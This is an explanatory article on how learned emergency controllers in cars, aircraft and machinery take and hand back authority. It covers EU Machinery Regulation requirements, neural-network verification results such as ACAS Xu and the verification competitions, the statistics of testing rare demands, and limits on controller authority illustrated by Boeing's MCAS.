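# Handover and override rules for learned controllers that take authority in emergencies

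## Controllers that take over in an emergency, and three requirements on them

An emergency controller takes control of a machine from the person or program operating it when an accident is seconds away. Automatic emergency braking in cars is the most familiar example. Some fighter aircraft have systems that pull up before the aircraft hits the ground, power grids have relays that disconnect a faulty line, and factory robots have devices that stop an arm when somebody steps too close. For decades engineers built such systems from explicit rules. Some newer ones contain neural networks or other trained components, and it is much harder to show in advance what those will do. This makes it harder to decide how much power an emergency controller should have over the people and machines it interrupts, and what backup it needs in case it is wrong.

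### A car closing on an obstacle

To illustrate with round figures, suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. On a dry road the brakes can slow the car by about 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration). A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the obstacle and reach the pedal travels 30 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. With a braking system that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car travels only 4 metres before braking and stops 11 metres short of the obstacle.

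Before the system acts, the driver has *authority*, the power to move actuators such as the brakes and steering in a car, the control surfaces in an aircraft, or the breakers in a power grid. Authority includes the power to override another party's commands. If the braking system has full authority, it brakes even while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. A system like this, which acts only when it predicts that an accident is near, is an *intervention layer*.

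In the simplest design, an engineer writes the rule, and the system brakes when the measured gap is smaller than the stopping distance plus a margin. A *learned controller* instead gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. A neural network might take in camera images and output a braking command, with no line of code corresponding to the decision to brake. Many designs combine the two, so that a trained network finds the obstacle in the image and a written rule sets the response. How well the rule works then depends on how well the network detects obstacles.

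Something may also have to take over from the emergency controller. A *fallback controller* is whatever takes authority when the controller in charge has failed or looks unsafe, and the *monitor* is the component that makes this judgement while the system is running. The fallback may be learned or non-learned. Its job is usually to reach a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can stay without further control and without serious danger. For the car, that means standing still, preferably outside the fast lane if it is on a motorway.

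### Three arrangements that people confuse

"AI with an emergency override" can describe at least three different designs, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another.

In one arrangement, a learned layer overrides a person. For example, a trained network applies a car's brakes when it predicts that the driver will hit something. The network may brake for a shadow, or the driver may have seen a gap that the network missed, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose command takes priority when they disagree. Once the danger has passed, the car also has to return control to a driver who may be startled or may not know what happened.

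A non-learned layer can also override a learned controller. For example, a trained network does the ordinary driving, and a rule written by engineers applies the brakes when the gap gets too small. There may be no person involved. Much of the safety argument then depends on the simple layer, which engineers can examine line by line. They still have to show that it brakes early enough and that the network does not keep steering the car into positions where braking no longer helps.

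The hardest design to judge puts a learned controller in charge of the emergency itself, with another controller as a fallback. For example, a trained network may be able to combine braking and swerving in ways no written rule captures, with full braking in a straight line as the fallback. The fallback has to start from whatever situation the network leaves. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres during half a second of bad steering, and the fallback may then be too late to prevent a crash it could have prevented half a second earlier.

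Real systems can combine these arrangements. A car may have a learned emergency layer that can override the driver and a written rule that can override the learned layer. For each transfer of authority, it still helps to identify who loses authority, who gains it, and which of the two learned its behaviour.

### Why an emergency is not just a harder version of normal operation

The obvious difference is how little time there is. In the example, braking alone is no longer enough after the car has travelled 15 metres, which takes three quarters of a second. No person can understand the situation and take over that quickly, so giving a human final authority has little effect unless the human acts beforehand or the emergency is slower. The learned controller's attempt and any intervention by a monitor and a fallback controller must all fit within the same three quarters of a second.

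Emergencies are also rare and involve unusual states. Engineers call each occasion when an emergency function has to act a *demand*. A car may go years without one. When one comes, the car may be sliding sideways or facing an overturned lorry, and data from ordinary driving contain few examples of either.

Whatever causes the emergency often degrades the sensor measurements too. Heavy spray blinds a camera, ice blocks an aircraft's airspeed probes, and a grid disturbance distorts the voltages that the relays measure. If the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback all rely on one camera, a dirty lens can make all three fail. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

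Finally, a safe state may not exist or may be out of reach. On a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop. Even with the fast reaction, it hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h. The controller can then only choose among bad outcomes, and an instruction to stop no longer fully specifies what it should do. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of standing still. On a power grid, disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its load onto the others.

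### Bounded, auditable, overridable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they put machinery on the EU market. In Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems, one paragraph sets three requirements for controllers of this kind. It applies to machinery "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. The labels bounded, auditable and overridable are shorthand for these requirements and do not appear in the law.

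The controller must be *bounded*, meaning that the control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A robot arm that dodges one worker by swinging into the neighbouring work cell breaks this requirement even if the dodge succeeds. An arm that stays in its own cell but stops too late does not break it, though it may well break the more general rule, also in section 1.2.1, that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

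An emergency controller must be *auditable*. Where software performs a safety function, the system must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and those data must remain available for one year after collection. They may be used only to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III, after a reasoned request from a national authority.

*Overridable.* It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. This is the least specific of the three requirements. "Correct" could mean pressing a stop button, taking over the controls, changing a setting or installing repaired software, and the provision does not specify who must be able to do it or how quickly it must work. A software fix installed next week would correct the machine in one sense, but it would not protect the worker in front of it today. A right to override is a reasonable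 interpretation of "correct", but not the only possible one.

In section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the European Union also requires manufacturers to set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. Most machinery must also have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, except machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The drafters therefore recognized that stopping is not always the right response, although they made it the normal one.

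The three requirements are also not absolute. The general principles of Annex III make all its safety requirements mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them as far as possible. This exception could matter a great deal for a learned controller that nobody can yet fully verify.

### Which machines, and which learned components

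These requirements do not bind the maker of the car in the example, because the Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under the European Union's separate vehicle-approval law, along with their systems and components. It also excludes means of transport by air, water and rail, as well as high-voltage switchgear and transformers. It does cover machinery mounted on a vehicle, so it applies to a crane on a lorry but not to the lorry's brakes. According to the preamble, the European Union left out transport because the Regulation addresses risks from the working of machinery, not from moving goods or people. Of the emergencies described so far, the Regulation therefore governs only the one with the factory robot. For cars, aircraft and most grid equipment, the three requirements are useful questions but have no legal force.

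Even for industrial machinery the boundary is unclear, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase most naturally suggests a machine that keeps changing after delivery, and the preamble refers to machinery that can learn to perform new actions. But manufacturers train many learned controllers once and freeze them before shipping. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reports considerable debate over the term and argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page that the compliance-software firm last updated in November 2026, the group drafting the European Commission's non-binding guide had not yet agreed its text on AI-based safety functions. If the term excludes frozen networks, the three requirements do not apply to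 most of the learned controllers in question, but a cautious manufacturer will assume that it includes them.

The same phrase decides who checks the product. Part A of Annex I lists six categories for which, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) summarises the law, assessment by a third party is compulsory. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work. Two of the six categories concern machine learning:

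- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, when a company sells them separately;
- machinery with embedded systems of that kind which nobody has sold separately, and then only in respect of those systems.

For machinery in the latter category, the notified body examines the embedded learned system, not the whole machine. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm this reading. The Regulation defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, whose failure endangers people, and without which the machine could still run. It can be pure software. This definition comes close to describing an intervention layer.

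Conventional, non-learned sensors that detect people, and logic units that perform safety functions, are in Part B of the same annex. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers of Part B products may certify their own work if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, whereas Part A products require a notified body. The law does not require a non-learned safety layer, but it makes one cheaper to certify. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to prefer, of the three arrangements, the one in which a learned controller runs the machine and a non-learned layer performs every safety function. The learned controller then seems to fall outside the two machine-learning categories, because it ensures no safety function. If the emergency layer itself is learned, a notified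 body is obligatory.

### When the rules apply, and what changed in 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries, including the European Parliament's, give 14 January, which the EU later corrected. The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, and machinery already on the market under that directive may stay there. Industry groups had asked for a delay to the cyber-security provisions, which include parts of section 1.2.1, but in April 2026 the European Commission told its expert group that it did not expect one.

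Until the summer of 2026, a second law was due to apply as well: the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. A manufacturer of a learned collision-avoidance device for a factory vehicle would have had to comply with both laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed that by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products under a Section B law, and these do not include the detailed requirements for high-risk systems.

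EU law requires the Commission to reintroduce those requirements by adding them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The 2026 amendments left the Regulation's January 2027 start date unchanged, so the existing text of Annex III will apply without these additions for up to eighteen months.

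Whether this weakens protection for machinery depends on delegated acts that have not been written yet. Lawmakers argue that two overlapping regimes burden manufacturers without making anyone safer, and they require the new provisions to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Agustin Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, disagrees. In IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, a report by an association of privacy professionals, he argues that the amendments take critical AI systems out of the rules and that the delegated acts could undermine current safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks, takes the middle view that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than drop them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated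 acts contain. That seems right, because a delegated act could spell out what "correct at all times" means for a machine that moves faster than its operator can react, or it could just repeat the AI Act's general wording.

Section 1.2.1 does not expressly require a non-learned fallback. A manufacturer must ensure that faults and logic errors do not lead to hazardous situations, and a simple rule-based controller behind the learned one is an obvious way to do that, but the section leaves the choice of means open. It also does not define a procedure for *handover*, the planned transfer of authority between two controllers or between a controller and a person. The closest provision elsewhere in Annex III is section 3.2.4, on the remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. It requires the machine to alert its supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that call for intervention,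 but does not specify how far in advance the alert must come. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

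## Why a learned emergency controller is hard to verify

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent errors in the control logic from causing hazardous situations, but it doesn't specify how to demonstrate this. An engineer can check a written braking rule by recalculating the stopping distance and testing cases on either side of the threshold. If the controller is a neural network, the engineer has only its thousands or millions of numerical weights to inspect, and no single weight represents "brake" or "obstacle".

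A convincing safety argument for such a controller has to establish three things:

- The specification, meaning the written statement of what the controller must do, is right.
- The network meets the specification for every input that the specification covers.
- The whole loop of sensors, network and physical machine stays safe.

Showing that a network obeys its specification does not guarantee that the specification is right or that the hardware will respond as expected. Suppose the specification tells a car travelling at 20 metres per second to brake fully when an obstacle is 30 metres away. That distance is just enough on a dry road, but on a wet road the car needs at least 50 metres, so it would crash even if the network obeyed the specification. Even when the specification and the network are both right, worn brakes may respond half a second late, which adds 10 metres to the stopping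 distance.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of what researchers know about proving properties of learned controllers comes from one family of small networks, those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu behaves much like an intervention layer. It outputs "clear of conflict" when no other aircraft poses a threat, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right when one does.

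The developers of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu first computed the right advisory for each situation by solving an optimisation problem, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons across six hidden layers and receives five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

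A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite, but a network also produces an answer for every point between them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier certification work had run the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argued that no number of sampled encounters could prove a continuous network free of faulty behaviour. They set out to check whole regions of inputs at once.

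### How a proof about a network works

A verification query consists of an input region, which gives a range for each input, and a property that the output must have everywhere in that region. For example, a toy network might decide whether an obstacle is in a car's path. Its only input, x, is the obstacle's sideways offset in metres, and the car brakes if the output score is below 1.5. The region is every offset from −1 to 1, and the property is that the score stays below 1.5, so that the car brakes for any obstacle within a metre of its centre line.

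The toy network has two ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Neuron A receives x, neuron B receives −x, and the score is A + B.

Testing a thousand offsets would leave gaps between them, so a verifier instead computes bounds for the whole range, layer by layer. A and B must each lie between 0 and 1, so the score must lie between 0 and 2. This neither proves nor refutes the property, which limits the score to 1.5. The bound is too loose because it allows A and B to both be 1, when one of them is always 0.

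The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, B is 0, and if x is negative, A is 0. The score is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

The verifier can also avoid the split by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, A is never more than (x + 1)/2 and B is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels out and the score is at most 1. If the braking threshold were 0.8, no proof would exist, and the verifier would eventually find a counterexample such as x = 0.9, whose score is 0.9. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network.

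In principle, a verifier can always split the problem into cases that each fix every ReLU as on or off. The network is then a linear function in each case, which standard methods handle easily. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 of them, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

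The verification method Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower (the advisory with the lowest score wins). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time, and timed out on the other four. When checking another property, it found a fault in one network, whose advice contradicted the lookup table in one region. Simulations had already shown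 this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The same ten properties now serve as an entry-level test in an annual contest between verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the number of teams rose to eleven a year later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, usually needed a few seconds or less. The best tools combine the two techniques from the toy example, linear bounds and splitting, and run them on graphics processors.

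The table gives the best tool's result on some of the other 2026 problems. The average time limits come from the organisers' six-hour cap on the sum of all time limits in each set.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow prediction for electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | at most about 5 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
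| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classification | 138 million | at most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, in the last row, has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its queries are much narrower. An ACAS Xu property covers a broad range of encounters, whereas a VGG16 query tests whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some queries to a single pixel, can alter the network's answer. Proofs for 18 such queries don't cover any other photographs.

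The traffic-sign result is more worrying for road vehicles. The three networks classify between 82% and 96% of the German test images correctly, but the tools proved none of the 45 robustness queries and found counterexamples to 36. These networks use binary weights to save computing power, so they may not be typical.

Verification has limits even for networks trained specifically to be provably robust. For one new problem set, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran 60,000 queries on six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% remained undecided. Sixty queries, chosen to over-represent the hard ones, went into the competition, where the best tool settled 38. But lack of computing time is often a smaller problem than lack of robustness. One of the six classifiers gets 57% of its test images right, but the verifier can prove for only 35% of the images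 that no small change would alter the correct answer. Timeouts account for little of that gap, because the verifier found a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one for roughly a fifth of the images.

A certifier also has to trust the verifier. In 2026 the organisers marked one answer from α,β-CROWN, and 94 from the tool in fourth place, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on hardware that rounds numbers, so a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic may fail on that hardware. It would help to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

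Checking whether a network meets its specification is close to a solved problem for small networks with a handful of physical inputs. An emergency controller that receives distances and speeds could well be that small, but one that receives camera images is not.

### A proof of the wrong property

The ACAS Xu work also shows that a plausible specification can be wrong. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but on inspection these turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn command they may continue the turn even if the intruder is now distant. Many of the counterexamples in today's competition may well be harmless too, so a failed query is a reason to look more closely but does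 not by itself show that a controller is dangerous.

The opposite error, where the proofs succeed but the controller is wrong, is worse because nobody notices it. If the optimisation that produced the lookup table assumed that intruders fly straight, a network that copies the table perfectly will also be wrong about an intruder that turns, yet every proof that the network matches the table will succeed.

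It is hard to write any specification at all for camera images. An engineer can define "closer than 30 metres", but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show an overturned lorry. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions over time, not pixels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that engineers can express about neural networks among the field's current challenges, along with scalability. Most verification queries about images therefore cover only small changes to a known picture. Such a proof gives reassurance about sensor noise, but it does not cover an overturned lorry that the network has never seen.

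Researchers at Stony Brook University tried to get around this by training one network to generate camera images of a vehicle at a given distance and connecting it to another that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then check whether the estimate matches the original distance, which is the property an engineer cares about. The best tools in 2026 settled 20 of the 21 queries of this kind. But the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it relies on a learned network, rather than the specification, to represent what real roads look like.

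### Closing the loop

Each query so far has concerned a single output of the network. An emergency controller produces many outputs in a row, and each one changes the situation in which the controller produces the next.

To verify the control loop, a tool starts from a set of possible machine states. It computes every output the network could give for those states, then uses the equations of motion to find every state the machine could reach by the next control step. It repeats the calculation from this new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers. To avoid missing any reachable state, the tool slightly overestimates the set at each step. These overestimates can accumulate until the sets include unsafe states that the real machine could never reach, and the tool then cannot determine whether the system is safe.

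*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In the problem closest to the braking car, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second with a gap of 79 to 100 metres, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. All four tools proved in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds that the follower keeps its safe distance for the next five seconds. A monitor could in principle run a proof that fast while the car is driving.

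However, the proof assumes favourable conditions. The car ahead brakes at only about 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of what a dry road allows. The starting speeds may vary by no more than 0.2 metres per second. The network receives the exact gap and speeds, so the proof does not cover a camera that misjudges them.

One of the other problems uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards the intruder's altitude, and must not come within 100 feet of it vertically during the next ten seconds. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the advisories maintain this separation. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, they found counterexamples. At 22.5, the system is safe if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted range of accelerations, but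 unsafe if the pilot always picks the least helpful one, even though the nine small networks are the same in both cases. When a controller works through a person, its safety proof depends partly on assumptions about how that person responds.

The specification covers only vertical distance, and during those ten seconds the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. A violation is therefore a bad sign, but not yet a near-collision.

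The assumed timing of a controller's updates can also change the verification result. Three of the tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating continuously, and under that assumption the controller fails. Both results can be correct, but only one applies to the system that will be built.

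None of the 12 problems has a network with more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. A spacecraft-docking problem whose network has two layers of 256 neurons remains unsolved. Simulations suggest that its controller is safe, but the calculated sets grow too fast to prove it. One tool succeeded, but only on a version with half the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools that also took part in 2025 solved essentially the same problems as they did then, although some of the calculations now run several times faster.

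Two developments are more encouraging. Designers can train a network so that it is easier to verify. On a task where a robot must steer round an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Designers can also train a second network, called a safety certificate, that defines a set of safe states, and then prove that the controller always keeps the machine within that set. Such a proof covers any length of operation, with no five-second limit. In the 2026 network competition, three tools settled all 12 queries about certificates, confirming six and refuting six. These queries involved control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the machine's state.

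Real emergency controllers often pass the output of a camera network, whose correct behavior nobody can specify, to a decision network whose correct behavior can be specified. Zheng and colleagues warn that information about uncertainty can get lost at each boundary between components, so strong results for one component do not establish that the whole system is safe. In response, some designers turn to testing, while many others leave the large network unverified and rely on run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the network and a fallback controller can take over from it.

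### How many emergencies it takes

Testing counts how often the controller fails without examining its internal workings. For an emergency function, the relevant measure is the *failure probability on demand*, the chance that the function fails when an emergency requires it.

Suppose that this probability is p, and that the controller faces n emergencies which are independent of each other and representative of those it will meet in service. The chance that it handles all of them is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01, a run of 100 successes has a chance of 37%, so a clean record of 100 is weak evidence that p is any lower. The usual convention is to ask for a record so long that a controller with failure probability p would achieve it only 5% of the time:

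(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a controller handles n emergencies without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per emergency is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. Showing a bound ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many emergencies without a failure.

The table compares 200 industrial robots with 150,000 cars, assuming that each machine faces one genuine emergency every five years.

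| Upper bound on p | Failure-free demands needed | Time for 200 robots | Time for 150,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1.5 years | less than a day |
| 0.01 | 299 | 7.5 years | 4 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 75 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 749 years | 1 year |

A large carmaker can thus collect evidence that a robot manufacturer never could, but it does so on public roads, where the unproven controller already controls the brakes. The carmaker also cannot count on a perfect record, and a single failure raises the number of demands needed to bound the failure probability at 0.01 from 299 to about 470.

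### What does not count as a demand

Most of the millions of accident-free kilometres that manufacturers report add nothing to this calculation. A car that drives 100,000 kilometres without an emergency contributes no demands, and its network has not had to handle the unusual inputs that an emergency brings.

The rate of false interventions, per hour or per kilometre, can be measured during ordinary operation. This rate matters because full braking for a shadow on a motorway can cause a crash.

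Repeating the same or similar tests adds little evidence. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so a thousand replays of one recorded emergency count as one demand. A thousand near-identical emergencies on the same test track count as only a few more. Engineers will find more faults if they choose the hardest cases they can think of, but the equation then no longer applies, because those cases occur with a different frequency in service.

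A computer can generate 29,956 simulated emergencies overnight, but they count as evidence only if they match real ones in kind and frequency. Suppose one real emergency in a hundred is of a kind the simulator cannot produce, such as spray that blinds the camera, and the controller fails in half of these. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.005, fifty times the bound of 0.0001 that the simulated record seemed to establish. Running more simulations does not reduce this error. Reducing it requires comparing the simulator with real emergencies, and data on those are scarce.

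By the same logic, 1.5 million fault-free simulated encounters with ACAS Xu would put the upper bound on the fault rate at about two in a million, provided that the simulations resemble real encounters. That would be strong evidence that faults are rare, which is what a regulator needs to know for many purposes, although Katz and colleagues were right that it would not prove faults are absent.

Retraining also makes verification harder. When engineers change one module of conventional software, they can often show that the others are unaffected. Retraining may change every weight in a network, and an improvement on wet roads can introduce a new error on dry ones. Strictly speaking, the record built up before retraining belongs to a different controller. Engineers can still replay the recorded emergencies to test the new version, but if they also used those recordings for training, a good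 result shows little more than that the network has learned them. A controller that keeps learning after delivery starts a new record with every update.

Formal proofs are easier to repeat than service experience when the networks change. The rules of the 2026 competition allow at most six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu queries, so a developer can rerun them on every new version of the networks but cannot repeat 75 years of service each time.

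### The limits of testing, and the claims within reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the classic case against relying on test records for conventional software. For the most critical aircraft functions, engineers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Applying the formula above to hours instead of demands gives a requirement of about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take 342,000 years on one test rig or 342 years on a thousand rigs running in parallel.

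Butler and Finelli also considered ways to shorten the testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers discover faults, but they too need excessive amounts of testing. Alternatively, separate teams can write several versions of a program, whose outputs are then combined by vote. This makes the calculated reliability much higher, but only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can confirm that at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

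Their argument leaves room for some claims about an emergency controller. If a robot meets an emergency once in five years and its controller fails in one emergency out of a thousand, each robot has an unhandled emergency once in 5,000 years on average. That may be acceptable, and a maker of mass-produced machines can collect the 2,995 demands needed. The argument applies fully to the harm a controller can cause by intervening when it shouldn't. A controller that can brake fully or take over the controls at any moment can cause an accident in any hour of operation, so its rate of false interventions per hour must be very low, and lower still if it has more authority.

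### Assurance through the development process

Aviation authorities have long known that nobody can test software for a billion hours, so they accept conventional flight software largely on evidence about how its developers worked: written requirements, reviews, and tests that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Supporters of learned components argue that the same approach can work for neural networks, and that it is unfair to demand a complete proof for a neural network if operating experience and process discipline are good enough for conventional software.

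No piece of code in a network implements a given requirement, so developers have to be rigorous about the data. They define the conditions in which the controller will operate and show that the training data cover them, including the rare ones. They keep the test data separate, record each training run so that others can repeat it, and check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware as it did in the laboratory. Aviation specialists call this *learning assurance*.

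A developer of a learned emergency controller for aircraft has official guidance to follow but no finished joint standard to certify against. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company MSBAI, lists guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024 and 2026) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (2024), which it describes as concept papers and roadmaps. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are still jointly writing a process standard for AI in aircraft. The paper notes that these sources do not form a single certification regime.

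Process and proof can also support each other. The European agency and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods for learning assurance. Collins has also supplied the verification competition with three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One requirement in their specifications is that the estimate move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries about the networks. Maintenance forecasting is far less urgent than collision avoidance, but these networks show how an engineering requirement can become a provable property of a trained network.

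Process evidence is useful because careful data work would catch many of the most important faults, such as a training set with no wet roads, but it does not give a failure probability. It is also less convincing for learned controllers than for conventional software. Decades of flying have shown that conventional software developed through a disciplined process rarely causes accidents. Learned controllers in emergency functions have no comparable record, and one will accumulate slowly because emergencies are rare.

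## Bounded authority: limits on what the controller may do

Nobody can yet show that a large learned controller will always act correctly, but engineers can limit the harm it does when it acts wrongly. A faulty network that can only brake a car gently for half a second is much less dangerous than one that can brake fully for any length of time.

Such a limit has several separate dimensions, and a design that covers most of them can still be unsafe. For an automatic braking system, the limits might be:

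- when it may activate: only above 10 km/h, and only if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away;
- which actuators it may use: the brakes but not the steering;
- how far it may move them: up to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared;
- how fast: taking at least 0.3 seconds to reach that deceleration;
- for how long: at most three seconds;
- how often it may repeat: once, until the driver has pressed a pedal;
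- which physical states it may not enter: standing still on a level crossing, for example.

The Machinery Regulation's limit on task and movement space mainly concerns physical states.

### Small corrections add up

If a controller may move a control surface by at most 2 degrees at a time, ten corrections in the same direction can move it by 20 degrees without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the limiting software stores the surface's position when the controller starts and blocks any movement more than, say, 4 degrees away from it, however many steps the controller takes. Somebody still has to decide when the software may store a new starting position, because resetting it too easily would again let small steps add up to a large movement.

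This weakness contributed to two airliner crashes that killed 346 people. The system involved, Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was software with no learned components.

### How MCAS gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air) rose above a threshold, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

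KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, describes how this authority grew. The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of the 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. Flight tests then showed that MCAS needed more authority at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

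Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, the second-lowest of four levels, and kept that rating when it quadrupled the limit. Its engineers reasoned that high speed was the worst case and that the high-speed limit had barely changed. It is unclear whether anyone at Boeing tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator, because one passage of the Indonesian report describes such a test, with a mild result, and another says it did not take place.

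Because the failure was classified as "major", Boeing did not have to carry out the more rigorous analyses that look for single points of failure, and it could rely on one sensor. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The next level up, "hazardous", would have required the chance of failure to be below one in ten million, which according to KNKT generally means using two sensors.

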